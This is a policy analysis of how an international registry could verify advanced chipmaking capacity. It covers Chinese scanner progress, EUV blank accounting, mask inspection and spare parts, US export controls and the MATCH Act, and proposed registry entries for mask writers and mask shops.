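In July 2026, several outlets reported that China had started making its own immersion scanners. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* and The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* both described this as mass production. The Standard relied on one unnamed source, who identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had absorbed teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups.

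"Mass production" somewhat overstates the program's progress. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) counted five delivered machines, compared with the 131 immersion scanners that ASML shipped in 2025. In validation, a fab checks whether a machine prints accurately and reliably enough for regular use. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes the program more cautiously as moving toward limited commercial deployment.

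Passing a 28 nm test would not make these scanners fit for 7 nm chips, which need more accurate alignment. SemiAnalysis gives an alignment error of 1.5 nm for one of ASML's best immersion models. Aishengna does not seem to have published a figure for its scanners.

Estimates of when China will have a 7 nm scanner differ by many years. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 for the first viable one. @lithos_graphein rejects forecasts of 2030 as too early for the immersion models that export controls now block. James also notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion resist, so a domestic scanner would still depend on imported resist.

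@lithos_graphein's main argument is that a newcomer has even less chance than Nikon of getting its scanners into advanced fabs while Chinese fabs can buy from ASML. Nikon has failed to do so, @lithos_graphein says, even though its immersion scanners are as good as ASML's. This is persuasive as long as fabs have a choice, but a fab that had lost access to ASML might accept a slower and less accurate machine. @lithos_graphein also expects Aishengna to benefit if ASML has to stop servicing its machines in China, because Aishengna could then take them apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve its designs.

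SMEE, an older Shanghai lithography company, is also making progress. In early 2023, SemiAnalysis reported that SMEE had shipped working scanners that print with 365 nm light, but that its 193 nm machines were not ready for production. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that by November 2026, SMEE said more than 90% of the key components in its scanners for wafer production were Chinese and the machines were moving into volume production. SMEE's figure is not evidence that it can build an immersion scanner, and the remaining components may be the hardest to make.

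Even a dry 193 nm scanner could matter, though. A fab can repeat the trick of growing film beside ridges, and so turn one printed line into four. The finest wiring on TSMC's 7 nm chips repeats every 40 nm, so the scanner would only have to print lines that repeat every 160 nm, with a half-pitch of 80 nm. For a dry scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.93, the formula from the first section gives:

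k₁ = 80 × 0.93 / 193 ≈ 0.39

That is well above the physical limit of 0.25. SemiAnalysis considered this route achievable, though less economical than immersion. It would be harder than the formula suggests, because the fab also has to cut the lines and connect the layers, which would take many more exposures and masks. But a registry that leaves out dry 193 nm scanners would depend on the extra cost to deter a government that may be willing to pay it.

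### Which machine China is likelier to replace first

Judging by what Chinese companies have delivered, China seems closer to making its own scanners than its own mask writers. Aishengna has five immersion scanners in fabs, and Naura, the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by 2025 sales, has started developing lithography tools, according to Tom's Hardware. No comparable progress on mask writers is public. Companies also have less reason to develop mask writers, because the market is small and Chinese mask shops can still buy foreign ones.

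For 7 nm chips, it is less certain whether China would have a useful scanner or a useful mask writer first. To match SMIC's planned capacity, a state needs dozens of scanners that print quickly and reliably every day, but only one or two mask writers, which can be slow. A mediocre Chinese mask writer might therefore be useful years before a mediocre Chinese scanner, provided the writer placed features accurately enough.

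A mask writer would also be easier than a scanner to develop quietly. Five scanners attracted international press coverage within months, but a single writer in SMIC's own shop might attract none. The lack of news about Chinese mask writers is therefore weaker evidence than a lack of news about scanners would be.

### What this would do to vendors' records

A registry could start with the sales records of ASML, Nikon, JEOL, NuFlare and IMS. Those records would cover nearly all relevant machines in China today, except Aishengna's first five and any that were transferred without the vendor's knowledge.

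If China makes its own scanners before its own mask writers, foreign suppliers' records will gradually miss more of its new production capacity. Five scanners might be enough for one secret line of 10,000 wafers a month, although Aishengna's have not yet been proven even at 28 nm. Mask writers would then become more useful to inspectors, because the new scanners would still need masks made on machines that JEOL and NuFlare had sold.

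A Chinese mask writer would weaken verification more, and sooner, because one unrecorded machine could make masks for several such lines. ASML's and Nikon's records would still cover most of the scanners those lines needed.

Once China builds both, inspectors will need delivery records from Chinese manufacturers. Aishengna is state-owned, so the government making the treaty declaration would also control the records used to check it. Inspectors could count machines as they leave the factory, but they would have to negotiate access before many had shipped.

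Vendors can also help track old machines. AEI says immersion scanners need specialized maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own staff in China. For 350 scanners, that would mean about 700 visits a year, and each visit could confirm where a machine is. A bill before the US Congress would end this servicing. Ending it might make the scanners harder to keep running, but would also remove one of the few independent ways to know where they are.

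## Would blanks, inspection tools or spare parts be easier to track than writers?

EUV blanks would be easier to track than mask writers, because two Japanese companies make nearly all of them and every new EUV mask uses one up. But tracking them would not catch a state that makes 7 nm chips on immersion scanners, because DUV masks are made from coated glass plates, which more companies sell in far larger numbers. Mask shops need inspection machines for both kinds of mask, but fabs also own such machines and can look for defects in other ways. A hidden multi-beam writer would eventually run out of spare parts, but probably only after it had made all the masks a secret program needed.

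### What goes into an EUV blank

The mirror is the hardest part of an EUV blank to make. It consists of 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and each boundary between the two materials reflects only a little light. The layers in a pair are about 2.8 and 4.1 nm thick, which makes the pair roughly half a wavelength thick, so the reflections from all 40 pairs leave in step and reinforce one another. Lee (2022), in *Ion Beam Deposition Technology for EUV Photomask*, a presentation from the American equipment maker Veeco, says the mirror reflects more than 67% of the light. A ruthenium cap about 3 nm thick protects it.

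Small errors ruin the plate. If the layers are slightly too thick or thin, the mirror reflects the wrong wavelength, and Lee allows a variation of only 0.2%. Lee also allows no particles larger than 50 nm. Such defects are practically impossible to repair, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Veeco Ion Beam Deposition technology reaches significant milestone*. A mask shop can sometimes position the pattern so that the absorber covers a defect, but only if there are very few defects.

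These demands explain why there are so few suppliers. *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a survey of the industry, reports that many companies tried to make good EUV blanks, but only HOYA and AGC managed to supply them for mass production. HOYA started its project in 2000 and reached volume production in 2020. AGC started in 2003 and, according to AGC (2020), began production in 2017. A state starting from nothing should expect to take many years, although it could hire people who have already made blanks.

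There may soon be a third supplier. The Korean company S&S Tech already makes DUV blanks, and its *Investors Relations* (2026) describes a plant for EUV products that the company set up in Yongin in October 2025. DIGITIMES's *Samsung tests domestic EUV masks to cut Japan reliance at 4nm* reports that Samsung has begun testing Korean blanks on a production line. Samsung has good reason to want another source, because HOYA has told it that capacity for 2027 is limited and cannot cover the extra blanks Samsung needs for memory, according to 快科技's *DRAM涨价潮再添一把火！EUV掩膜也卡脖子* (2026). HOYA is building another plant in Singapore but does not expect it to open until fiscal 2028, according to its *Review of Operations*.

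For now, the shortage would help inspectors. A blank maker that is turning down orders from Samsung would notice an unfamiliar buyer.

The machines that deposit the mirror layers may come from even fewer companies. Lee describes Veeco's ion beam machine as the industry's standard tool for both the mirror and the cap. It knocks atoms off a target with a beam of ions, and the atoms settle on the plate as a smooth film. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University, told TheElec that no company could make EUV blanks without it. Ahn also said that a majority of Japanese blank makers used Veeco's equipment, so some may have an alternative. A treaty body could ask Veeco for its delivery records and learn of a new blank plant before the plant shipped anything.

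The switch to 12-inch masks would give inspectors another chance to start tracking early. According to *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026), TSMC plans to begin qualifying its suppliers by 2031. Blank makers will probably need new or rebuilt deposition machines for the bigger plates.

### Counting blanks in and masks out

Inspectors could check each mask shop with a simple balance:

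missing blanks = opening stock + blanks received − masks shipped − rejects − test plates − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors draw up similar balances for uranium and plutonium. Their results are never exact, because they have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. Mask blanks can be counted individually, so an honest shop should have none unaccounted for.

Inspectors could get the number of blanks a shop received from the blank makers HOYA and AGC as well as from the shop. This second source is especially useful at captive shops, which keep all their own mask records but still have to buy blanks from other companies. Inspectors could also compare the blank makers' total shipments with what registered shops received. A shipment to an unregistered address might lead them to an undeclared mask shop that they could not find from a registry of writers alone.

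Suppose a shop starts the year with 100 EUV blanks, receives 1,000 and ends with 120. It ships 855 masks, rejects 85 and uses 40 blanks for tests. That accounts for all 980 blanks used, so the balance is zero. The yield is 91%, the same as in the eBeam Initiative's 2020 survey.

The next year is identical, except that the shop also makes 12 EUV masks for a secret 5 nm chip. At the 74% yield that Fujimura and Willis reported for 2019, that takes about 16 blanks. The shop orders 16 extra and reports all of them as rejects:

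| | Honest year | Year with a secret set |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock plus blanks received | 1,100 | 1,116 |
| Masks shipped | 855 | 855 |
| Reported rejects | 85 | 101 |
| Test plates | 40 | 40 |
| Closing stock | 120 | 120 |
| Missing blanks | 0 | 0 |
| Reported yield | 91.0% | 89.4% |

The balance is still zero, and the fall in yield would not prove anything. If each plate fails independently, the number of rejects typically varies by about nine from year to year by chance alone. A new product or a bad batch of resist could easily add 16 rejects.

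Inspectors could close this gap by counting the rejected plates themselves. The shop has reported 101 rejects but has only 89 to show, because the other 12 are good masks in use elsewhere. To pass the count, it would need 12 substitutes with the right serial numbers. Blank makers could make substitution harder by recording where each plate's tiny defects are. *EUV mask technologies* describes a machine from the Japanese company Lasertec that uses EUV light to scan a blank for such defects in 45 minutes. This method would work less well as blanks improved, because a nearly perfect plate has few defects to identify it by.

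This kind of balance tracks plates, not the patterns written on them. If a shop wrote the secret design on a blank and shipped it to a declared fab as an ordinary order, the totals would still match.

A state could also stockpile blanks before the treaty. Making two sets of 12 masks a year would use about 32 blanks at the lower yield, or 160 over five years. Regional figures from GII Research, a seller of market studies, add up to about $590 million for EUV blanks in 2024. Prices are not public, but if each blank sells for $20,000 to $50,000, that is about 12,000 to 30,000 blanks a year. A large chipmaker could put 160 aside without anyone noticing.

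### Why DUV blanks are harder to count

DUV blanks have more suppliers. MarketPublishers' *Global Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* names Shin-Etsu, HOYA, AGC, S&S Tech and ULCOAT, and puts the top five's share of all mask blanks, including those for display screens, at over 93%. MarketPublishers' *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* includes a company in Changzhou, China. Neither is strong evidence about who can make blanks good enough for a 7 nm mask, but China would clearly have some existing industry to build on. S&S Tech alone has more than 30 customers and exports about 70% of what it sells.

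The bigger problem with tracking blanks is their volume. Only 2,789 of the roughly 600,000 masks in the 2019 survey were EUV masks, according to Semiconductor Engineering. If both figures count only good masks, the 11 companies surveyed used about 638,000 blanks, including roughly 3,800 for EUV. The EUV share has certainly grown since then, but a secret 7 nm mask set needs only about 40 blanks, counting rejects, compared with the roughly 38,000 plates the companies would have scrapped in the survey year.

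Ordinary fabs need the same kind of plate for 28 nm chips, so an order for DUV blanks is weak evidence of what the buyer intends to print. HOYA reports rising demand for these blanks from China, where many new 28 nm fabs are opening. A shop could also get a blank without buying new glass, by stripping a rejected plate back to bare glass and having it coated again. That is much less practical for an EUV plate, because the mirror would have to be rebuilt.

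### Printing from an uninspected mask

Each 910C mask holds only one copy of the die, so a single serious defect on any layer's mask can ruin every die on every wafer. If a mask holds many copies of a smaller die, the same defect might ruin only a fraction of the fab's output.

The chance that a whole set is usable without inspection is:

chance of a clean set = yⁿ

Here y is the share of masks that come out good and n is the number of masks. With 30 critical masks and a 94% yield, the chance is 16%. At the 75% yield assumed earlier for a secret shop, it falls to about 0.02%. The real odds would be somewhat better, because shops reject some masks that would still print working chips. But a program that skipped inspection would probably waste months of production on chips that don't work.

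The American company KLA is the main supplier of inspection machines for DUV masks. KLA's *Reticle Manufacturing* recommends its Teron 640e for masks at 7 and 5 nm and an older, cheaper line, the TeraScan 597XRS, for 32 nm and above. The older machine might still find most of the serious defects on a 7 nm immersion mask, since multi-patterning keeps the lines on each mask fairly coarse, but it would have more trouble with the thin assist bars. KLA also makes machines that check whether features are in the right place, and a shop writing masks for multi-patterning would find it very hard to work without one.

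EUV masks are harder to inspect because some defects lie under the surface of the mirror. Shops use three methods:

- DUV light, on machines like KLA's Teron, shows particles and faults in the absorber but can miss buried defects.
- Electron beams show the finest surface detail. KLA sells a machine with several electron columns.
- EUV light shows defects much as a scanner would see them, including buried ones, and works through a pellicle. Lasertec (2025) says it launched the first such machine for patterned masks in 2019. KLA was still working on a rival in 2024.

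After finding a defect, the shop has to decide whether it matters. The German optics company ZEISS makes a microscope that imitates an EUV scanner's optics and shows how the defect would print. *EUV mask technologies* names no other company that makes one. Judging defects takes skill even with the right machines. Sayan and colleagues describe a growing gap between the defects Intel's mask shop can detect and those worth repairing.

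A violator might not need Lasertec's EUV-light inspection machine, though it otherwise looks like a good candidate for a registry. In 2023, industry experts estimated that shops inspected only 30% of EUV masks with EUV light and expected the share to reach 63% by 2026, according to Semiconductor Digest. Shops therefore checked most of the masks used to make EUV chips in 2023 some other way. Engineers are still improving the alternatives. *Photomask Technology 2025* (Melvin and Philipsen, 2025) covers a new machine that inspects EUV masks with 193 nm light and two systems that repair them automatically.

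A fab can also look for mask defects by printing a test wafer and searching for faults that appear in the same place in every copy of the mask's pattern. This is slow and uses scanner time, and somebody still has to repair the mask, but it relies on wafer inspection machines that every advanced fab already has.

Fabs also own mask inspection machines. KLA sells models for checking masks on delivery, after cleaning and at intervals during production, and Lasertec released a faster EUV-light model for fabs in 2025. A registry of inspection machines would have to cover many wafer fabs as well as mask shops. A hidden mask shop could also send its masks to a declared fab for inspection. But the fab's machines record the masks they scan, and inspectors could compare those records with the list of masks from registered shops. This comparison might be more useful than a list of the machines' locations.

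### How long a hidden writer could run without its vendor

The assembly containing a multi-beam writer's aperture plate and beam-switching chip wears out, and as far as outsiders know, only the vendor supplies it. IMS says the assembly lasts more than 2.5 years on average across all IMS machines, and some units have lasted more than 5.5 years. IMS cites a life of about one year for NuFlare's design.

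IMS is describing a competitor, but the difference has a physical reason. Electrons reach NuFlare's assembly with ten times the energy they have when they reach IMS's, and when they hit the plate they produce X-rays that slowly damage the chip's electronics. The one-year figure already accounts for measures to limit this damage.

Neither figure is reassuring for a treaty, because one secret production line needs only two sets of critical 7 nm masks a year. At the earlier estimate of 17 sets per writer each year, an average IMS assembly would last for more than 40 sets and a NuFlare one for about 17.

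A hidden writer would also spend most of its time idle. Writing two mask sets a year would take 800 hours, while a writer in a busy commercial shop runs for about 7,000. If radiation damage builds up only while the beam is on, a NuFlare assembly that lasts one year in commercial use would last almost nine in a secret shop. The owner could buy a spare or two before cutting contact with the vendor.

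Other parts would probably fail first. The writer also depends on an electron source, vacuum pumps, fast electronics and a very precise stage, and engineers have to keep all of them calibrated. Small temperature changes can shift the pattern during a long write, so KLA sells a sensor plate that records temperatures inside the writer for 24 hours. There seem to be no public figures on how long a multi-beam writer works without vendor service. A few years of light use seems plausible if the owner has trained staff and spare parts, and writing masks for a stockpile would take only months.

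Tracking the switching assemblies would still take little work. If there are about 100 multi-beam writers and IMS made 75 of them, IMS replaces at most about 30 assemblies a year and NuFlare about 25. The vendors could number each assembly and require the old one back before sending a new one. Without that rule, a shop with an assembly that lasts five years could claim after two that it had failed, and put the replacement in a hidden machine.

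VSB writers depend less on a single special part, because they have no beam-switching chip. Their electron sources wear out and the openings that shape the beam get dirty, but a skilled workshop has a better chance of replacing these parts or taking them from a retired machine. Some VSB writers are also so old that vendors may no longer support them. A rule on spare parts would therefore be weakest for the machines a state needs for 7 nm immersion masks.

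### Comparing the checkpoints

| What inspectors track | Main suppliers | Masks covered | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks | HOYA, AGC, perhaps soon S&S Tech | EUV only | a stockpile, or good masks reported as rejects |
| Machines that deposit EUV mirrors | Veeco | EUV only | blanks from an existing plant |
| DUV blanks | at least five companies | DUV only | ordinary orders, recoated plates |
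| Mask inspection machines | KLA, Lasertec | both | older machines, test wafers, a fab's own machine |
| Beam-switching assemblies | IMS, NuFlare | EUV and some DUV | light use, spares, a VSB writer |
| Electron-beam mask writers | IMS, NuFlare, JEOL | both | old masks, an unregistered writer |

EUV blanks and the machines that make them have fewer suppliers than writers, which favors tracking them, and Al Ramiah and colleagues had already put EUV blanks on their proposed register. Blank records would mostly help inspectors catch a declared EUV fab that was printing from undeclared masks. A secret program could use EUV masks only if it had EUV scanners, which come from a single company and are the easiest machines to count.

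Inspection machines are the only alternative in the table that covers both kinds of mask, but they are easier to do without than a writer. A program that has no mask inspection machine can print test wafers instead and accept a worse yield. Without a writer, it would have to rely on old or diverted masks or use one of the slower methods.

The easiest useful step would be to ask HOYA and AGC to report every EUV blank they ship, and to require mask shops to keep rejected EUV plates until inspectors have counted them. For DUV masks, inspectors would still have to find the writers.

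## What rules on mask equipment already exist, and could a registry build on them?

A registry could take its definitions and much of its starting data from existing export controls. US law already requires a license to export advanced mask writers to China, and its definition should cover every writer that can make masks for a 7 nm chip. But export controls mainly deal with the sale. They generally don't require owners to report where a writer is years later, they don't apply to machines that stay in the country where they were built, and China has not agreed to them.

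### Which writers need an export license

Many countries that make chip equipment base their export controls on the same list, which the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on. The list covers civilian goods with military uses, and each member writes those goods into its own law. The US and EU lists both put chipmaking equipment under item 3B001. Austria follows the EU list, and Japan keeps its own. Austrian and Japanese thresholds for mask writers are probably the same as the US ones or close to them, but negotiators would have to compare the texts.

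The US wording is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It covers machines that are specially designed for making masks and draw with a steered electron, ion or laser beam. The machine must also meet at least one of two tests:

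- The spot size is "smaller than 65 nm" and the image placement is "less than 17 nm (mean + 3 sigma)".
- The second-layer overlay error is "less than 23 nm (mean + 3 sigma)" on the mask.

Image placement is how far features land from where they should be. Second-layer overlay is how far out of alignment a second pattern is with the first when the machine writes on the same plate twice. "Mean + 3 sigma" is the average error plus three standard deviations, so almost every feature has a smaller error than the stated figure.

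Multi-beam writers easily meet the first test. IMS's beams are 20 nm wide, and NuFlare gives a positioning accuracy of 1.1 nm for its latest machine. Variable-shaped-beam (VSB) writers are a less obvious fit because their beam has no fixed spot size, but the second test doesn't depend on spot size and should cover accurate VSB writers.

A writer at the 17 nm limit would probably be too inaccurate to make masks for a 7 nm chip. By the earlier calculation for laboratory machines, two masks with errors of that size would be misaligned by about 6 nm on the wafer, or 30% of a 20 nm gap. The thresholds are therefore loose enough to cover any writer accurate enough to make masks for AI chips, as well as many that are not.

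Some laser writers may be among the extra machines. Their spots are too large to meet the first test, but an accurate laser writer could meet the second. A registry could leave them out by covering only electron-beam writers.

A separate entry covers machines that draw directly on wafers with an electron beam, if their smallest beam is 15 nm or less or their overlay error is under 27 nm. Both laboratory machines described earlier, with errors of up to 9 nm and 20 nm, would meet the overlay test. Neither entry includes a speed criterion, so a registry would need to add one, such as the 100 million points per second suggested earlier, to exclude slow research tools. Neither specifies plate size, which is useful because the same definition would cover writers for the planned 12-inch masks.

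An older and wider US export-control entry, 3B991, includes electron-beam systems for mask making with a "shaped, non-Gaussian beam profile", which describes VSB writers. The entry carries much lighter license requirements, but a registry that aimed to list every VSB writer could use the same wording.

SemiAnalysis wrote in early 2023 that mask-making tools faced no restrictions. It was probably referring to the newer controls aimed at China, because the mask-writer thresholds are in the older, general part of the list.

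Governments can still approve sales that require a license, though. Guanshi, the new mask shop in Ningbo, received electron-beam writers in 2024 and 2025, probably from Japan. If Japan uses similar thresholds, its government must have approved those sales and should have records of who bought the machines and where they were going.

The United States also claims authority over some foreign machines made with American technology. For mask writers, this applies to sales involving certain Chinese companies that it has linked to advanced chipmaking. The 2024 rule largely leaves allied governments to control their own exports, so the most useful license files are in Austria and Japan.

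### Masks, blanks and software

US law is stricter about EUV masks and blanks than about DUV ones. The table summarizes the 2024 rule.

| Item | Where a US license requirement applies |
|---|---|
| EUV masks | every country, with some exceptions |
| EUV blanks | China and many other countries, but not close allies |
| DUV masks with a phase-shift layer | the same, except for some memory chips |
| Machines that deposit EUV mirrors | China and other countries under a US arms embargo |
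| EUV pellicles and the machines that make them | the same |
| Machines that inspect EUV blanks or masks | the same |
| Software that corrects DUV mask patterns | narrower rules, because it also has uses in older chips |
| Ordinary coated blanks larger than 125 mm | a few countries, under anti-terrorism rules |

The rules for DUV masks might not cover a plain chromium mask for an AI processor. One entry covers masks for chips listed under item 3A001, but AI processors have their own item, 3A090. Another covers masks with a phase-shift layer, a film that shifts the light waves to sharpen the printed edges, if the scanner's light has a wavelength below 245 nm. Many masks for immersion scanners have this layer, but plain chromium masks do not. A registry should therefore define masks by the chips they print rather than by the film on the plate.

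The planned 12-inch masks could create another gap. The entry for EUV blanks covers only those that comply with SEMI P37, an industry standard written for 6-inch plates. Larger blanks might fall outside the entry until someone updates the standard or the law.

The new software rule is broad, covering programs that use computer models to predict, correct or check how a DUV mask will print. The Bureau of Industry and Security said such software can help a fab print features smaller than 40 nm with DUV scanners and split a layer among several masks.

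The same rule clarifies that a software key, the code that unlocks a program, needs the same license as the program itself, even when the key is a renewal. Software companies could support a registry by refusing to renew keys for mask shops that are not on it. This would not affect a shop with a permanent key or a pirated copy.

### Khan's recommendation to control masks

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended that the United States and its allies refuse licenses by default for EUV and immersion scanners, masks, photoresists, and the software China needs to build and run advanced fabs.

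Khan argued that China could not make advanced chips without these products and could get them only from the United States and its allies. Withholding them would keep China dependent on imported chips, so allied governments could block sales of chips for uses such as military AI or surveillance while still allowing most commercial sales. Khan expected the dependence to last, partly because only 8% of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese chip subsidies went to equipment and materials, compared with 65% for fabs.

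Much of what Khan's brief proposed is now US law, though the brief may not be the reason. EUV scanners, EUV masks and the most accurate immersion scanners (those with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less) need licenses. Slightly less accurate immersion scanners, with an error of up to 2.4 nm, face lighter rules. The controls on DUV masks are less complete than Khan proposed.

Controls on masks also work only against a country that buys its masks abroad, and SMIC appears to make its most advanced masks itself. A registry would be more useful here because it would list the mask writers in SMIC's own shop. But it would need China's cooperation in addition to that of the suppliers, which was all Khan's plan needed.

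### The MATCH Act

The main proposal to tighten these rules is the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in April. U.S. agencies would have 60 days to list chipmaking equipment that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make well enough or in large enough volumes. Allied countries would then have until day 150 to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines, for example by restricting the American parts inside them.

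The bill names immersion scanners but not mask writers. The agencies' list would still have to include all equipment, materials and software that already need a license for any destination in a country of concern. That should cover writers that meet the 3B001 thresholds, EUV blanks and phase-shift masks. Advanced writers would probably qualify anyway, because no Chinese electron-beam mask writer is known to be in production. Older VSB writers would be covered only if the agencies listed them.

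The biggest change for mask shops would be the loss of service. The bill defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. Servicing a listed machine in China would require a license, and the policy would be to refuse it.

An exception covers exports to existing fabs that foreign companies own and operate. Mask shops don't make chips, so it is unclear whether the Photronics and DNP plant in Xiamen or Tekscend's plant in Shanghai would qualify.

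The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a somewhat softer version. It would give the agencies 90 days for their review and allies 240 days to act. It would require licenses for servicing at key chip plants, and the law would expire after five years.

Congress had not passed the MATCH Act as of December 6, 2026, but was close to a decision. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defense bill and vote before the year-end recess (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Congressional leaders have agreed to add three export-control bills to the defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). MATCH is probably one of them, because Senator Jim Banks says the defense bill includes legislation from Senator Pete Ricketts, who introduced MATCH (IANS, 2026, *Republican Senator says US must pass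 chip export-control law now*).

The Dutch government is trying to get MATCH removed from the defense bill. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) quotes the Dutch trade minister telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in the dispute, but *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar objection. Austria and Japan could face the same pressure over mask writers. A registry would depend on both governments for delivery records, so imposing controls on them first could make the registry harder to negotiate.

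### What these rules would give a registry

Export licensing would give a registry tested definitions and a partial history of sales. License applications identify the buyer, the machine and its destination. These records would be most complete for sales to China and least complete for trade between allies, which often needs no license. Records for old VSB writers may also be missing, since US law generally requires exporters to keep records for only five years.

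Vendors' sales records should fill many of these gaps. They also cover machines that never crossed a border, such as a NuFlare writer in a Japanese mask shop. But no foreign vendor or licensing office would have a record of a writer built in China for use there.

Existing rules are weakest after a machine is delivered. Under the US definition, a transfer within a country happens only when the machine's user or use changes. In the 2024 rule's example, an exporter ships a tool to a warehouse and the buyer later moves it to the intended plant. The second move is not a transfer, so it needs no license. By the same logic, a company might be able to move a writer from its mask shop to another building without permission, as long as it used the writer for the same purpose and the original license didn't forbid the move.

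The written rules cover resale better. One commenter on the US rules warned that Chinese fabs might resell equipment, or even a whole production line, to companies that make military products. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, published in October 2023, that such transfers already needed authorization. It added that vendors usually have staff on site and that some licenses require a Chinese import certificate. Those checks would do little to locate an old mask writer that its vendor no longer services.

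The closest thing to a registry in US law is a license exception for certain fabs that make older chips. The exporter notifies the government 45 days before shipping a machine, reports its installation within 30 days, and confirms every year that the fab is not using it for advanced chips. The exporter must report any change in use within one business day of learning about it. The exception does not apply to equipment under 3B001, so it leaves out advanced mask writers, but its reporting schedule would suit them well.

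The paperwork for a registry would be manageable. The bureau expected the exception to generate 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year, with only one company eligible at the start. A registry of all electron-beam mask writers would need about 310 to 510 annual confirmations. If one writer in 20 moved or changed owners each year, which is a guess, the registry would also have to record 16 to 26 of these changes annually.

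None of this provides China's consent. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's opposition to adding export controls to the defense bill in July. China has little reason to declare its mask writers if the declarations would help other governments cut off their parts and service. A treaty could instead allow vendors to service any registered writer and require them to refuse service to all others, which would give owners a practical reason to register.

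### A registry entry for a mask writer

The registry could define a mask writer as any machine that draws on plates with one or more electron beams and meets either of the US accuracy tests. It should drop the condition that the machine is "specially designed" for making masks, because the owner of a laboratory machine could say it was not designed for that. Laboratory machines would count only if they also met the speed threshold. To cover every VSB writer, the registry could add the shaped-beam wording from 3B991, with no accuracy test.

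| What the entry records | Who reports it | How inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker, model, serial number and delivery date | vendor | compare the machine with the vendor's delivery list |
| Serial numbers of the electron column, the stage and any beam-switching assembly | vendor | look inside during a service visit |
| Beam type, writing speed and largest plate | vendor | compare with the vendor's acceptance test |
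| Measured placement and overlay errors | owner | have the machine write a test mask |
| Owner, operator and responsible government | owner | compare with the sales contract and license |
| Building and room | owner | visit, or fit a sealed location device |
| Status: in use, idle, in storage, in transit or scrapped | owner | check seals and the machine's running hours |
| Upgrades, major repairs and past locations | vendor and owner | compare service reports from both |

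The part numbers are included because an owner could move a writer's valuable parts into another frame and leave the empty machine for inspectors to count. Owners would need to remeasure the errors after an upgrade.

### A registry entry for a mask shop

A mask shop's entry would link its machines to the masks that leave the building. It should contain:

- the owner, the address and a floor plan, and whether the shop is captive or merchant
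- every writer on the site, by registry number, and the main inspection and repair machines
- the finest masks the shop can make, and its yearly writer hours
- the number of critical masks it wrote, shipped, rejected and destroyed in the past year
- the fabs that received those masks
- its stock of EUV blanks, and where it keeps rejected plates
- any area closed to inspectors because of military work, and the writers inside it

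The shop could report totals to the whole treaty body and keep customers' names in a sealed file that inspectors open only during a visit.

Under some conditions, US law already requires an exporter that sends high-bandwidth memory to a packaging plant to check that the same number of units comes back inside finished chips. If the counts differ by more than 1%, the exporter can't ship more until it resolves the discrepancy, and it must tell the government if it can't resolve it. A registry could use the same rule to count EUV blanks, but without the 1% allowance.

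### Resale, relocation and scrapping

When a mask writer is resold, the seller and the buyer should both notify the registry at least 45 days before it moves. The seller would stay responsible for the machine until the buyer confirmed its arrival and inspectors or the vendor checked the serial numbers. If only the seller reported, a writer could leave one country's list without appearing on another's. The same rule should apply to leases, bankruptcies and company takeovers, in which the legal owner may change while the machine stays where it is.

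A relocation would need the same notice even if the owner and the use stayed the same, which would close the gap in the US definition of a transfer. Moving a mask writer takes weeks of dismantling and recalibration, so owners would rarely need to do it at short notice. Inspectors could seal the electron column before the move and unseal it at the new site. If the mask writer did not arrive by the declared date, the registry would list it as missing and alert the other treaty members.

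An owner who wants to scrap a mask writer should have to keep it until inspectors have seen its electron column and any beam-switching assembly destroyed. The stage and electronics could go to another registered writer as spare parts, with their serial numbers moved to that machine's entry. The scrapped writer's entry should stay on the registry permanently so inspectors can recognize its parts if they turn up elsewhere.
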